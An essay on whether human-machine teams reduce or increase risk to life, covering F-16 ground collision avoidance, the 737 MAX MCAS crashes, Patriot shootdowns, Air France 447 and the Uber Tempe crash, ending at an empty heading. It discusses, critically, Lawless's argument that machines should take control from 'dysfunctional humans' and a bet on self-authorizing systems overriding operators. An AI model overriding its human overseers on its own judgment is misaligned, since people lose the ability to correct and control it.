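# Do human-machine teams reduce or increase risk to human life?

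## What a human-machine team is and how risk to life is measured

A human-machine team is one or more people and one or more machines whose actions jointly determine an outcome. Examples include a radiologist and software that marks suspicious spots on scans, a driver and a car that steers itself on the motorway, a fire crew and a drone, and a soldier and a weapon that picks out targets. In each case, the team's actions can cause or prevent a death.

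A single number can't show whether human-machine teams reduce or increase risk to human life. It would have to average over hospitals, roads and battlefields, and it would hide choices about what the team is compared with, whose deaths count, and whether to count them per decision or in total. Changing any of these choices can reverse the result for the same people and machine. The risk also can't be calculated from how well the people and the machine perform separately. A team's performance is not an aggregate of individual performances, according to *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, so a good doctor and good software may still perform poorly together.

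Researchers disagree about how broadly to define "team". The National Academies committee held that an AI system can be a team member if it takes on roles and responsibilities and can function interdependently with the other members. The committee added that a teammate need not be human or the equal of a human, and that people need not give up control to have one; a person and a dog make a good team. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) also starts from human-animal teams, and argues that people work with autonomous systems rather than merely using them. In *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) ranked related terms by how closely people and machines collaborate and how independently the machine acts. They placed human-machine interaction, which happens through an interface, low on both measures and human-autonomy teaming high on both.

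The broad sense of "human-machine team" is more useful for counting deaths, because a death caused by a doctor following a wrong suggestion from software counts whether the software is called a teammate or a tool. But the broad sense covers many kinds of team. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 54 experimental studies by features such as who leads and how members communicate. They found five main types of team, plus eight studies whose combinations of features matched no other study's. They doubt that findings transfer freely from one type to another.

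### Four roles for the machine

In most of the experiments that Hughes and Habli reviewed, the machine advises a person, as a navigation app does when it suggests a route that the driver can take or ignore. Engineers say there is a "human in the loop" when a person must approve the machine's proposal before it takes effect.

Software's advice can fail to help even when it is correct. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) works through an invented case in which software recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller. The idea came from a real incident in December 2023, when an aircraft declared a fuel emergency and a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to land it sooner. In the invented case, the recommended order may change too often for the controller to follow, or the controller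 may need longer to understand it than the emergency allows.

A machine that acts under supervision does the work itself while a person watches and stays ready to step in. An everyday example is driver assistance that keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead. Under UN Regulation 171, such systems support the driver rather than replace them, and the driver must keep supervising both the system and the road.

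Some machines do dangerous work in a person's place. For example, a builder can inspect a storm-damaged roof with a camera drone instead of sending a worker up a ladder. The National Academies committee included dangerous work, along with dull and dirty work, among the jobs that people would rather leave to a machine. Even a simple machine can save a life this way, because it keeps the person away from the danger.

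A machine may also override the person. An emergency lane-keeping system warns a driver who is drifting over the line and can steer the car back. It overrides the driver for a second or two, and if it has detected the road incorrectly, the car may have moved before the driver can correct it. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Australian Design Rule 107/00* (2025), a consultation draft, sets out requirements for these systems in passenger cars and light goods vehicles.

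During a single journey, a car can advise the driver, steer while the driver supervises, and override the driver. A casualty figure for "cars with automation" therefore mixes arrangements that fail in different ways.

### Interdependence, trust and handover

Team members are interdependent when what one can or should do depends on what another does. Hughes and Habli used a scale from the psychology of teams that runs from pooled work, where members contribute without interacting, through sequential work and back-and-forth exchange, to intensive work, where all members act as a unit. According to *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), interdependence in practice requires that a machine's teammates can see what it is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct it.

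Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a machine when the person cannot be sure that it is right. *Trust in automation*, a research review by Lee and See, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. An operator may trust an automatic system but not use it because there is no time to switch it on.

Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how reliable the machine is in the current situation. Too much trust leads to misuse, in which people rely on automation when they should not, and too little leads to disuse, as with the paper-mill operators in Lee and See's review who rejected automated controllers. Trust can also be too coarse, meaning that it barely changes even when the machine's ability varies widely between situations.

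Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to remain aware of this tendency (European Commission, *Article 14*). Experiments on trust can test whether awareness is enough.

Handover is the moment at which control passes between machine and person. Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the car issues a "transition demand", and the person in charge must take control before a set period ends. If the driver does not respond, UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the car to be able to stop, according to the text reproduced by the motor-industry site MarkLines. A fallback is useful because people who work with automated systems tend to be slower to detect and understand a problem, which the National Academies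 call being "out-of-the-loop".

### Compared with what, and whose lives

Whether a human-machine team reduces or increases risk to life depends on whether it is compared with the person alone, the machine alone or an all-human team. Suppose that out of every 100 patients with a deadly condition, a doctor alone misses four, the software alone misses two, and the two together miss three. The team reduces the risk compared with the doctor alone but increases it compared with the software alone. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* cites research that found a similar pattern, in which human-AI combinations performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

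Regulators of automated driving specify in the rules what a system is compared with. UN Regulation 157, in the copy on the legal database Lexploria, requires an automated lane keeping system in some conditions to do at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* describes two models in the regulation for identifying which motorway situations are preventable. The system must avoid an accident in those situations. "Competent and careful" is a demanding standard because real traffic includes tired and drunk drivers, so a machine could do better than the average driver and still fall short of a good one.

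Sometimes nobody would have done the job without the machine. When a commander sends a robot into a collapsed building that is too unstable for people, the proper comparison is with no search at all.

Any measure of risk must also specify whose lives it counts, because the same machine can affect operators, patients or people awaiting rescue, bystanders and, in war, civilians quite differently. A bomb-disposal robot lowers the risk to the technician but does not change the risk to people in the next building. Regulation 157 covers both occupants and other road users, requiring that the system endanger neither. An army that counts only its own losses may record a reduction in risk when it has actually transferred the risk from its soldiers to someone else.

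### Expected deaths, per decision and in total

Whether to count per decision or in total is a matter of arithmetic, and a single formula connects the two:

*expected deaths = number of decisions × chance of a fatal error per decision × deaths per fatal error*

"Expected" here means the average over many repetitions. The number of decisions measures exposure, which is how often or for how long people are in situations where an error could kill them. On the road, exposure can be measured in miles or hours instead. The chance of a fatal error is for the team as a whole, and it depends partly on whether the person and the machine tend to make mistakes on the same cases. Deaths per fatal error may range from one for a misread scan to hundreds for an airliner crash.

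In an illustrative case, each fatal error kills one person. A machine cuts the error rate from 2% to 1%. It also makes the work faster and cheaper, so the number of decisions rises from 100 to 1,000.

| | Decisions | Chance of a fatal error | Fatal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the machine | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| With the machine | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| With the machine, at the break-even rate | 1,000 | 0.2% | 2 |

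If a human-machine team halves the rate of fatal errors per decision but makes ten times as many decisions, it makes five times as many fatal errors. To keep the number of fatal errors from rising, it would have to cut the error rate to a tenth of what it was.

Whether ten deaths from error are worse than two depends on what the extra 900 decisions are for, because the formula counts only deaths from error. Suppose the decisions concern emergency patients who would otherwise go untreated, that 5% of these patients would die without treatment, and that treatment saves everyone except where a fatal error occurs. Without the machine, 45 of these patients die untreated and two other patients die from error, so 47 die in total, compared with ten with the machine. Now suppose instead that the extra decisions are air strikes that would not otherwise have taken place, and that each fatal error kills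 a bystander. Eight more bystanders die, and nothing offsets those deaths unless the strikes prevent deaths elsewhere. The same error rates and growth in use can therefore reduce or increase total deaths, so a falling error rate alone does not show whether the machine saves lives.

### What studies and accident reports can measure

It is hard to find real figures for the formula, partly because deaths are rare. If a fatal error occurs once in 10,000 decisions and a machine halves that rate, a trial with 10,000 decisions in each group would average one death without the machine and half a death with it. Chance could easily produce more deaths in the group with the machine. Researchers therefore often measure a surrogate outcome, a result that stands in for deaths, such as how early a tumour is found, how soon an ambulance arrives or how quickly a driver brakes.

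A surrogate measure is useful only to the extent that improving it improves survival. Finding a tumour earlier saves nobody if the tumour would never have killed the patient, or if early treatment works no better than late treatment. A drone that locates a buried person sooner helps only if a crew can also start digging sooner.

Much of the research on teams is even more weakly linked to risk to life. Of the 54 studies that Hughes and Habli analysed, 29 used experiments or simulations, 17 used commercial video games, six used games built for the study and two used coursework. The most common goal, in 20 of the studies, was to win the game. Chen and colleagues similarly describe the 76 studies in an earlier review as mostly laboratory work of limited use in the real world. Researchers can use such experiments to learn how people and machines coordinate, and to isolate causes in a way they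 can't in a busy hospital. But they can't convert a score in a football game played with cars into a number of deaths on a ward.

Accident reports deal with real danger and often show in detail how a team fails, but not how often this happens. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. To estimate how common such failures are, we would also need the number of voyages on which the equipment worked and the number on which it failed but someone on the bridge noticed. Neither kind of voyage produces an accident report. In the terms of the formula, accident reports supply the errors but not the number of decisions to divide them by. Ten reports of crews who obeyed a false alarm could mean ten failures in a thousand flights or ten in ten million.

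Most averted deaths leave no record. Usually no one files an accident report when automatic braking stops a car before it hits a child, or when a nurse ignores a wrong dose shown on a screen. Nobody can therefore tell from accident files alone whether machines or people prevent more deaths.

Where deaths are common, records may miss the failures too. If a very sick patient dies after a doctor followed bad advice from software, the death certificate may list the disease but not the advice. Aviation does somewhat better because investigators also examine close calls, including the fuel emergency of December 2023. But close calls only add to the list of things that went wrong. Calculating a rate also requires records of routine activity, such as hours flown, miles driven or patients seen.

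## The case that human-machine teams save lives

Human-machine teams may save lives because a machine can replace a person in a dangerous position, keep watch when people tire, and act when a person cannot. In the formula for expected deaths, the first lowers people's exposure, and the other two lower the chance of a fatal error.

Bomb-disposal robots, rescue drones and uncrewed aircraft that fly beside a crewed fighter can all go into danger in place of a person. Even a machine that does the job badly may protect the person it replaces.

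A machine that keeps watch is useful because people's attention fades over long, quiet stretches. In *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and Human-Machine Teams*, Lawless, Mittu and colleagues (2019) point to the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car detected her six seconds before impact, while the human operator took hold of the wheel less than a second before impact and braked a second after it. They conclude that the car was faster than the person. But its emergency brakes were not operational, and Uber had not programmed it to share what it had detected, so detecting her early did not save her.

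The third mechanism matters most when a person can't respond to a warning, such as after fainting. Lawless and colleagues quote Gill Pratt, Toyota's top research executive, who described a milder version for cars. His "guardian angel" would leave drivers in control almost all the time and intervene only to help them avoid poor decisions or imminent dangers, for example when they were distracted or drunk.

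### Lawless's argument for machines that intervene

William Lawless, who teaches mathematics and psychology at Paine College, makes the broadest version of this case. In *Bidirectional Human-AI/Machine Collaborative and Autonomous Teams* (2024), he argues that discussions of AI concentrate on how machines affect people and how people can intervene in machines, for instance by approving a drone's actions, but overlook the need for machines to intervene for "dysfunctional humans". He also says the technology to protect human life better is "available today", and lists self-driving cars, drones that fly and land by themselves, and reusable rockets.

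His first example is Germanwings Flight 9525. In March 2015 the co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and set the autopilot to descend into the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. The terrain alarm sounded before impact, but it could only warn the co-pilot, who wanted to crash. Lawless and colleagues had argued in 2019 that a machine could put the aircraft into a safe mode in such a case. They wrote that software trained for a team would have a model of the person's job as well as its own, so it could take over when a train driver went too fast or a co-pilot steered for the ground.

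The second example is an F-35 fighter whose pilot ejected over South Carolina in September 2023. The jet flew another 60 miles without him before it crashed, killing no one. Marine Corps investigators found that the jet could still fly when he ejected, but also that he was flying through heavy rain with electrical and display failures. The F-35 is an awkward example of a dysfunctional human because the machine had malfunctioned too.

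One objection is that people should not give machines power over life and death, as a *New York Times* editorial argued about weapons. In *Interdependent Autonomous Human–Machine Systems*, Lawless (2022) responds by asking whether we should not permit "the most capable agents, human or machine" to save people under threat. This partly changes the subject, because the editorial was about machines that choose whom to kill and his examples are machines that prevent a death. One can consistently ban the first and allow the second. The harder problem for Lawless is that a machine built to prevent deaths can also cause them.

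Lawless bet on his view in *Will a Self-Authorizing AI-Based System Take Control from a Human Operator?*, which AI Magazine published in 2019 in a column for predictions that can be clearly judged at their deadlines. He bet in favour, Ranjeev Mittu of the US Naval Research Laboratory bet against, and Donald Sofge, a computer scientist at the same laboratory, refereed. Lawless later described the bet as a hunch that human-machine teams might achieve autonomous operations within five years, which would put the deadline in late 2024. Neither the magazine nor the three men appear to have announced a winner. The result may depend on what "self-authorizing" means. Some F-16s could already take control from their pilots when the men made the bet, but only under rules that the US Air Force had approved in advance.

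Lawless's 2024 paper offers no data on deaths. He doesn't estimate how many lives machines would save by intervening, or how many people they would kill by intervening when nothing was wrong. The research he summarises is mostly about team structure, which he models using entropy. His examples show that people sometimes fail in ways a machine might correct, but he gives no evidence that a machine has done so.

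### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The best evidence comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which Lockheed Martin developed with NASA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory. The system is meant to prevent "controlled flight into terrain", in which an aircraft hits the ground, water or an obstacle without any sign that the crew had lost control of it. According to Air Force statistics cited in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, these crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. They can happen when a fighter pilot faints under high g-forces, loses track of which way is up, or concentrates too hard on a target to notice the ground.

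The Air Force began installing the system on F-16s in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two F-16 pilots died in separate crashes of this kind in the last two months of that year, both after becoming disoriented. It also reports that the system saved two other pilots within four months of its introduction.

In *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*, Doby (2014) explains that the software combines the aircraft's position and velocity with a digital map of the terrain. According to Lockheed Martin, it also uses aircraft performance data to predict whether a collision is imminent. If it predicts one, the flight controls roll the wings level and pull up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity.

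The software can't simply act at a fixed height, because the room needed to pull out of a dive depends on the aircraft's speed and angle. A simplified calculation, which treats the pull-up as part of a circle flown at constant speed, gives a rough idea:

*radius of the pull-up = speed² ÷ ((load in g − 1) × 9.8 m/s²)*

*height lost = radius × (1 − cosine of the dive angle)*

At 250 metres per second and 5 g, the radius of the pull-out is about 1,600 metres. The jet would lose about 210 metres of height while pulling out of a 30-degree dive and about 800 metres from a 60-degree dive. If it starts upside down, it must first roll upright, and in the steeper dive it loses more than 200 metres for each second it spends rolling. A height that is safe for one dive may therefore be far too low for another.

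The system waits until the last moment because fighter pilots often fly low or dive towards the ground on purpose. A system that stepped in earlier would keep interrupting them, and they might reasonably switch it off. Engineers call an unnecessary intervention a "nuisance". *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) sets two conditions for avoiding nuisances. The recovery must use the strongest command that the flight controls allow, and at its lowest point the aircraft must just reach the edge of a preset safety zone above the ground. If a gentler pull would have worked, or if the aircraft stays above that zone, the software could have left the pilot in control for longer. Waiting this long leaves little room for error in the map or the aircraft's position.

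Predicting a crash is also much easier than working out what is wrong with a pilot. Lawless writes that a modern fighter takes control when it detects that its pilot has lost consciousness from a high-g manoeuvre. Lockheed Martin describes a simpler mechanism, in which the system predicts an impact and responds the same way whether the pilot is distracted, overloaded or unconscious. The F-16's record is therefore stronger evidence for machines that respond to a predictable crash than for machines that judge whether a person is fit to be in charge.

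The system works without the pilot's input, but the pilot can override it with a paddle switch on the F-16's control stick. Pilot and machine can also recover the aircraft together. Lockheed Martin describes a case in which a student training with the Arizona Air National Guard fainted during a high-speed manoeuvre. The system began to roll the jet upright and pull up, and the student regained consciousness and pulled harder.

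Published counts of the pilots saved differ slightly:

| Source | Pilots saved | Aircraft saved |
|---|---|---|
| AFRL, older count | 11 | 10 F-16s |
| AFRL, newer count | 12 | 11 aircraft |
| Lockheed Martin | 13 | 12 F-16s |

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the newer of the two official counts, 12 pilots saved since September 2014, but the count is undated and may be out of date. The older count comes from an AFRL article about the National Commission on Military Aviation Safety, which recommended collision-avoidance systems to the US armed services. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* also credits the technology with saving three F-22s, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020. The F-22 has one seat, so adding these to Lockheed Martin's figure gives a total of 16 pilots. The system remains in use, and Holloman Air Force Base's *Airmen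 work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows crews maintaining it in May 2026.

These counts are more convincing than most claims about averted deaths, because the system acts only when a crash is seconds away. Popular Science describes two pilots who fainted over Nevada about six months apart and would almost certainly have died without the system. A few other cases may be less certain, because the F-16 can pull up to 9 g, and a pilot who was conscious but distracted might have noticed the ground a moment later and recovered with a harder pull.

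A count of saves doesn't give a death rate, because it leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent and any that it caused. AFRL says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of the F-16 crashes it was designed to prevent. If those crashes cause 75% of F-16 deaths, the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths (0.98 × 0.75). This projection assumes that the system creates no new dangers and that pilots don't take more risks because they have it. Measuring the actual effect would require comparing deaths per flight hour with and without the system, in similar kinds of flying.

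Even so, the F-16 is a good example of a human-machine team saving lives. When the pilot is unconscious, nobody is flying the aircraft, so almost any competent recovery by the machine is better than none.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Software also overrode the pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, and both crashed, Lion Air Flight 610 off Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 near Addis Ababa in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people, about 27 times as many as Lockheed Martin says Auto GCAS has saved. The comparison is crude because an airliner carries far more people than a fighter, but that also means a mistaken override on an airliner can kill far more people.

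The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. Boeing added it because the MAX's engines, which were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, tended to push the nose up further when it was already high. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. On both flights the sensor reading was wrong. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots brought it back up, and MCAS pushed it down again.

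*Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (2022), a paper on designing machines that adapt to the people they work with, describes crashes that fit this pattern. The designers had not equipped the machine to detect a "tug-of-war" with the human, and the machine "won". The paper recommends planning for people to take manual control when a machine malfunctions.

MCAS and Auto GCAS both take control without asking, but they differ in almost every other respect that matters here:

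| | Auto GCAS on the F-16 | Original MCAS on the 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Navigation data, checked against a terrain map and aircraft performance data | One of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors |
| Limits of authority | A roll to wings-level and a 5 g pull-up, only when a crash is imminent | Nose-down movements that could repeat for as long as the false reading lasted |
| Pilots' knowledge | The Air Force publicly announced the system as it introduced it | Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual |
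| Override | A switch on the control stick | Thumb switches gave brief relief; a lasting stop required cutting power to the stabiliser motor and turning a wheel by hand |

Auto GCAS uses several kinds of data, but a wrong map or position could still cause errors. However, a mistaken activation normally pulls the jet away from the ground, whereas mistaken MCAS activations pushed airliners towards it, sometimes only minutes after take-off. An unnecessary pull-up may spoil an attack or endanger another aircraft nearby, but the pilot usually has time to recover.

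The pilots' knowledge and the ease of override were separate problems. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft and survived by cutting power to the stabiliser motor. They could override MCAS without having heard of it, but only after working out which part of the aircraft was malfunctioning. Boeing had told airlines how to respond by the time of the Ethiopian crash. That crew also cut the power, but at high speed the force of the air made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

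Boeing's repair kept the automatic override but limited it. The revised MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and can't push the nose down harder than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the control column. US regulators allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020.

The MAX therefore shows that a machine's ability to override people isn't a safety feature by itself, but it doesn't show that machines should never do so. Auto GCAS has a good record partly because its designers gave it one narrow task, made it act late, and let the pilot cancel it.

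Letting pilots cancel an automatic pull-up is a problem for Lawless's Germanwings example, because a suicidal co-pilot could cancel it too. To stop him, designers would have to prevent whoever is at the controls from overriding the machine, but then an honest crew couldn't override it when it was wrong. Designers could require a second person to approve the override, perhaps the captain or someone on the ground, but that takes time, and a crew fighting a fault may have very little. The machine would also have to keep a hostile pilot from the controls and land the aircraft, not just pull up for a few seconds.

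Lawless's argument is easier to make for the F-35, because the pilot had ejected and software would not have had to overrule anyone aboard. If software had steered the jet towards empty land or water, it would have increased the risk to people below only if its mistakes were more dangerous than an unguided crash.

Deliberate airliner crashes are very rare, so whether a system that can take control from the pilot saves lives depends heavily on how often it does so by mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that a pilot tries to crash one flight in every 100 million and the system always prevents it, but that the system also wrongly takes control on one flight in every 10 million. Over 100 million flights, it would make one justified takeover and ten mistaken ones. If one in ten of the mistaken takeovers ended in a crash, the system would cause as many crashes as it prevented.

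## The case that human-machine teams cost lives

Auto GCAS rescues pilots who can no longer fly the plane, but in most automated systems the machine does the routine work and a person must step in when it fails. People who think human-machine teams endanger lives argue that people must then do the hardest work when they are least prepared. On this view, making a machine more reliable can make its supervisor worse at handling the failures that remain.

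### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The classic version of the argument is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about operators in industrial control rooms, with some examples from aircraft. By an "irony" she meant a result directly opposite to what one would expect. Designers who think operators are unreliable try to remove them, but leave them whatever tasks the designers can't automate, including noticing that the machine has gone wrong and taking over from it.

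Taking over from a machine requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An experienced operator can bring an industrial process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. After watching a machine for a long time, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. The operator also takes over when something is wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

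Operators need time to understand what the process is doing. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. A supervisor who must act within seconds of an alarm doesn't have time to do this.

Watching more carefully does little to solve the problem. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Alarms help, but someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Asking operators to log the readings doesn't guarantee attention either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control.

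The argument therefore runs from a reliable machine to an idle supervisor, who loses track of the situation, takes over late and makes a fatal mistake. Whether this makes the team more dangerous overall depends on two quantities:

*chance of a fatal error = chance that the machine fails × chance that the person fails to correct it*

A more reliable machine lowers the first but may raise the second. Some invented figures show how the balance can tip:

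| | Machine fails | Person fails to correct it | Fatal errors per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original machine, practised supervisor | Once in 1,000 hours | 10% of the time | 10 |
| Machine twice as reliable, idle supervisor | Once in 2,000 hours | 50% of the time | 25 |
| Machine ten times as reliable, idle supervisor | Once in 10,000 hours | 50% of the time | 5 |

The most dangerous machine in a human-machine team is one that still needs a supervisor but works well enough that the supervisor stops paying attention.

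Bainbridge's main remedy was practice, either by regularly taking manual control or by using a simulator. She thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would get so little practice at work. But simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend her idea in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, arguing that the remedies of training, procedures and design can also make the problem worse.

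She did not oppose automation in general. She wrote that when a failure develops within seconds, a reliable automatic response is necessary, and that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Her paper explains how automation could cause deaths, but it gives no accident rates, so other evidence is needed to establish whether it does.

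### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. Patriot uses a ground radar and interceptor missiles to defend against aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it, but in automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) argues that the Army had set its crews up for such an accident. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is crowded and a radar track is easier to misread. The Army at first told units not to use automatic mode, but came to rely on it after using Patriot against Iraqi Scud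 missiles in 1991. Hawley warned against this in an unpublished 1992 paper. The Army instead reduced its crews' training and experience.

The first shootdown happened in the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, as a British Tornado descended towards its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry, reports that Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria were broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world, and the descending Tornado matched them. The aircraft should have answered an electronic "friend or foe" signal, but its equipment for doing so had failed, probably because of a power fault that gave no warning in the cockpit.

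The Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them and had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so they knew little about what else was in the sky. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and they fired, as their rules allowed. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. US Central Command concluded the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

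Commanders then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, which would let the system stay in automatic mode without firing and give people a second look at any target. On 2 April, according to Hawley, radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only for them to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker locked on to a US Navy F/A-18. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, however, the battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile.

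In both cases a person was nominally in charge. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) says that the operators were "in the loop" and kept the final decision to fire. If Hawley is right, this overstates human control in the second shootdown, because the director triggered the launch without intending to.

The crews' problems mostly fit Bainbridge's argument. Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to examine the shootdowns, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the skills officers needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". But the briefing attributed this to 12 years of training that focused on ballistic missiles, which was the Army's choice rather than an inevitable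 effect of automation.

Patriot's record looks much worse when friendly shootdowns are measured per engagement than per flight. Hawley (2007) counts two friendly aircraft among 11 US engagements, or 18%, in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of how the Army fitted the system to its soldiers. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted some 41,000 coalition flights, so Patriots shot down about one in 20,000. With so many flights and about 60 Patriot units, even a tiny chance of misidentification could produce a shootdown.

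The board also called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the missiles killed coalition troops. A single missile can kill many people, as in 1991, when a Scud killed 28 US soldiers in a barracks in Saudi Arabia after a Patriot failed to intercept it. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces that failure to a timing error that built up as the computer ran. Specialists had already written a fix, but gave it low priority because they doubted crews would run the computer for that long without restarting it.

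Patriot may therefore have saved more lives in 2003 than it took, although nobody knows how many people the nine missiles would have killed. The stronger criticism is that the Army could have made the same interceptions with fewer mistakes. Adding human control alone would not have achieved this. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so Hawley says the decision effectively took Patriot out of use. There happened to be no more missiles to intercept.

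### Air France Flight 447

An Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. The final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, describes a handover that lasted less than four and a half minutes.

The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two co-pilots were in charge while the autopilot flew. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The computers detected that the readings disagreed, disconnected the autopilot and switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. The cockpit displays did not clearly show the pilots that the airspeed readings disagreed.

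The pilots knew they had lost reliable speed readings but did not carry out the procedure for this. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and slowed until it stalled. The readings were valid again within about a minute. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot said the aircraft was stalling. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but the three men did not work out what was happening.

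The warning became misleading because the software treated the angle readings as invalid when the measured speed was very low. The alarm stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, and when a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings could become valid and the alarm could start again.

This is close to Bainbridge's chain. The autopilot normally handled high-altitude cruise, and the BEA found that the co-pilots had no training in flying manually at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. They then had to do so at night, without warning, and with less help from the computers than usual. Horowitz and colleagues add that keeping manual control did not save the crew because they did not understand how the automated system would respond.

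But the loss of the autopilot did not make the crash inevitable, since other crews had lost their airspeed readings to ice and flown on safely. The BEA also criticised how the crew worked together, including the lack of a clear division of tasks when the captain left. When the autopilot disconnected, the pilots faced a problem they were badly prepared for, and they made it much worse.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

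On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Lawless, in *Toward a Physics of Interdependence for Autonomous Human-Machine Systems*, treats the car and its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, as a two-member team. The car was on its second lap of a fixed route. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the final seconds:

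| Time before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Detected Herzberg but classified her as a vehicle | Looking down, away from the road |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | Switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Looked down until about 1 second before impact |
| 1.2 seconds | Determined that a collision was imminent and held back its response for one second | Still looking down |
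| 0.2 seconds | Sounded an alert and began to slow down | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | Still travelling at about 39 miles per hour | Took the steering wheel |

The car's software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It also discarded its record of an object's earlier movements whenever it reclassified the object, so it kept losing the information it needed to predict Herzberg's path. Uber had added the one-second delay to avoid braking for false alarms and expected the operator to handle real emergencies.

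The NTSB found that the operator, Vasquez, had repeatedly looked at her phone during the trip, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also faulted Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

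Uber's test vehicle was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which Uber disabled while its software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. These were the manufacturer's own simulations, but they suggest that Uber's team of car and operator was more dangerous than the same car with an ordinary driver and its standard safety equipment.

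### Blame and human oversight

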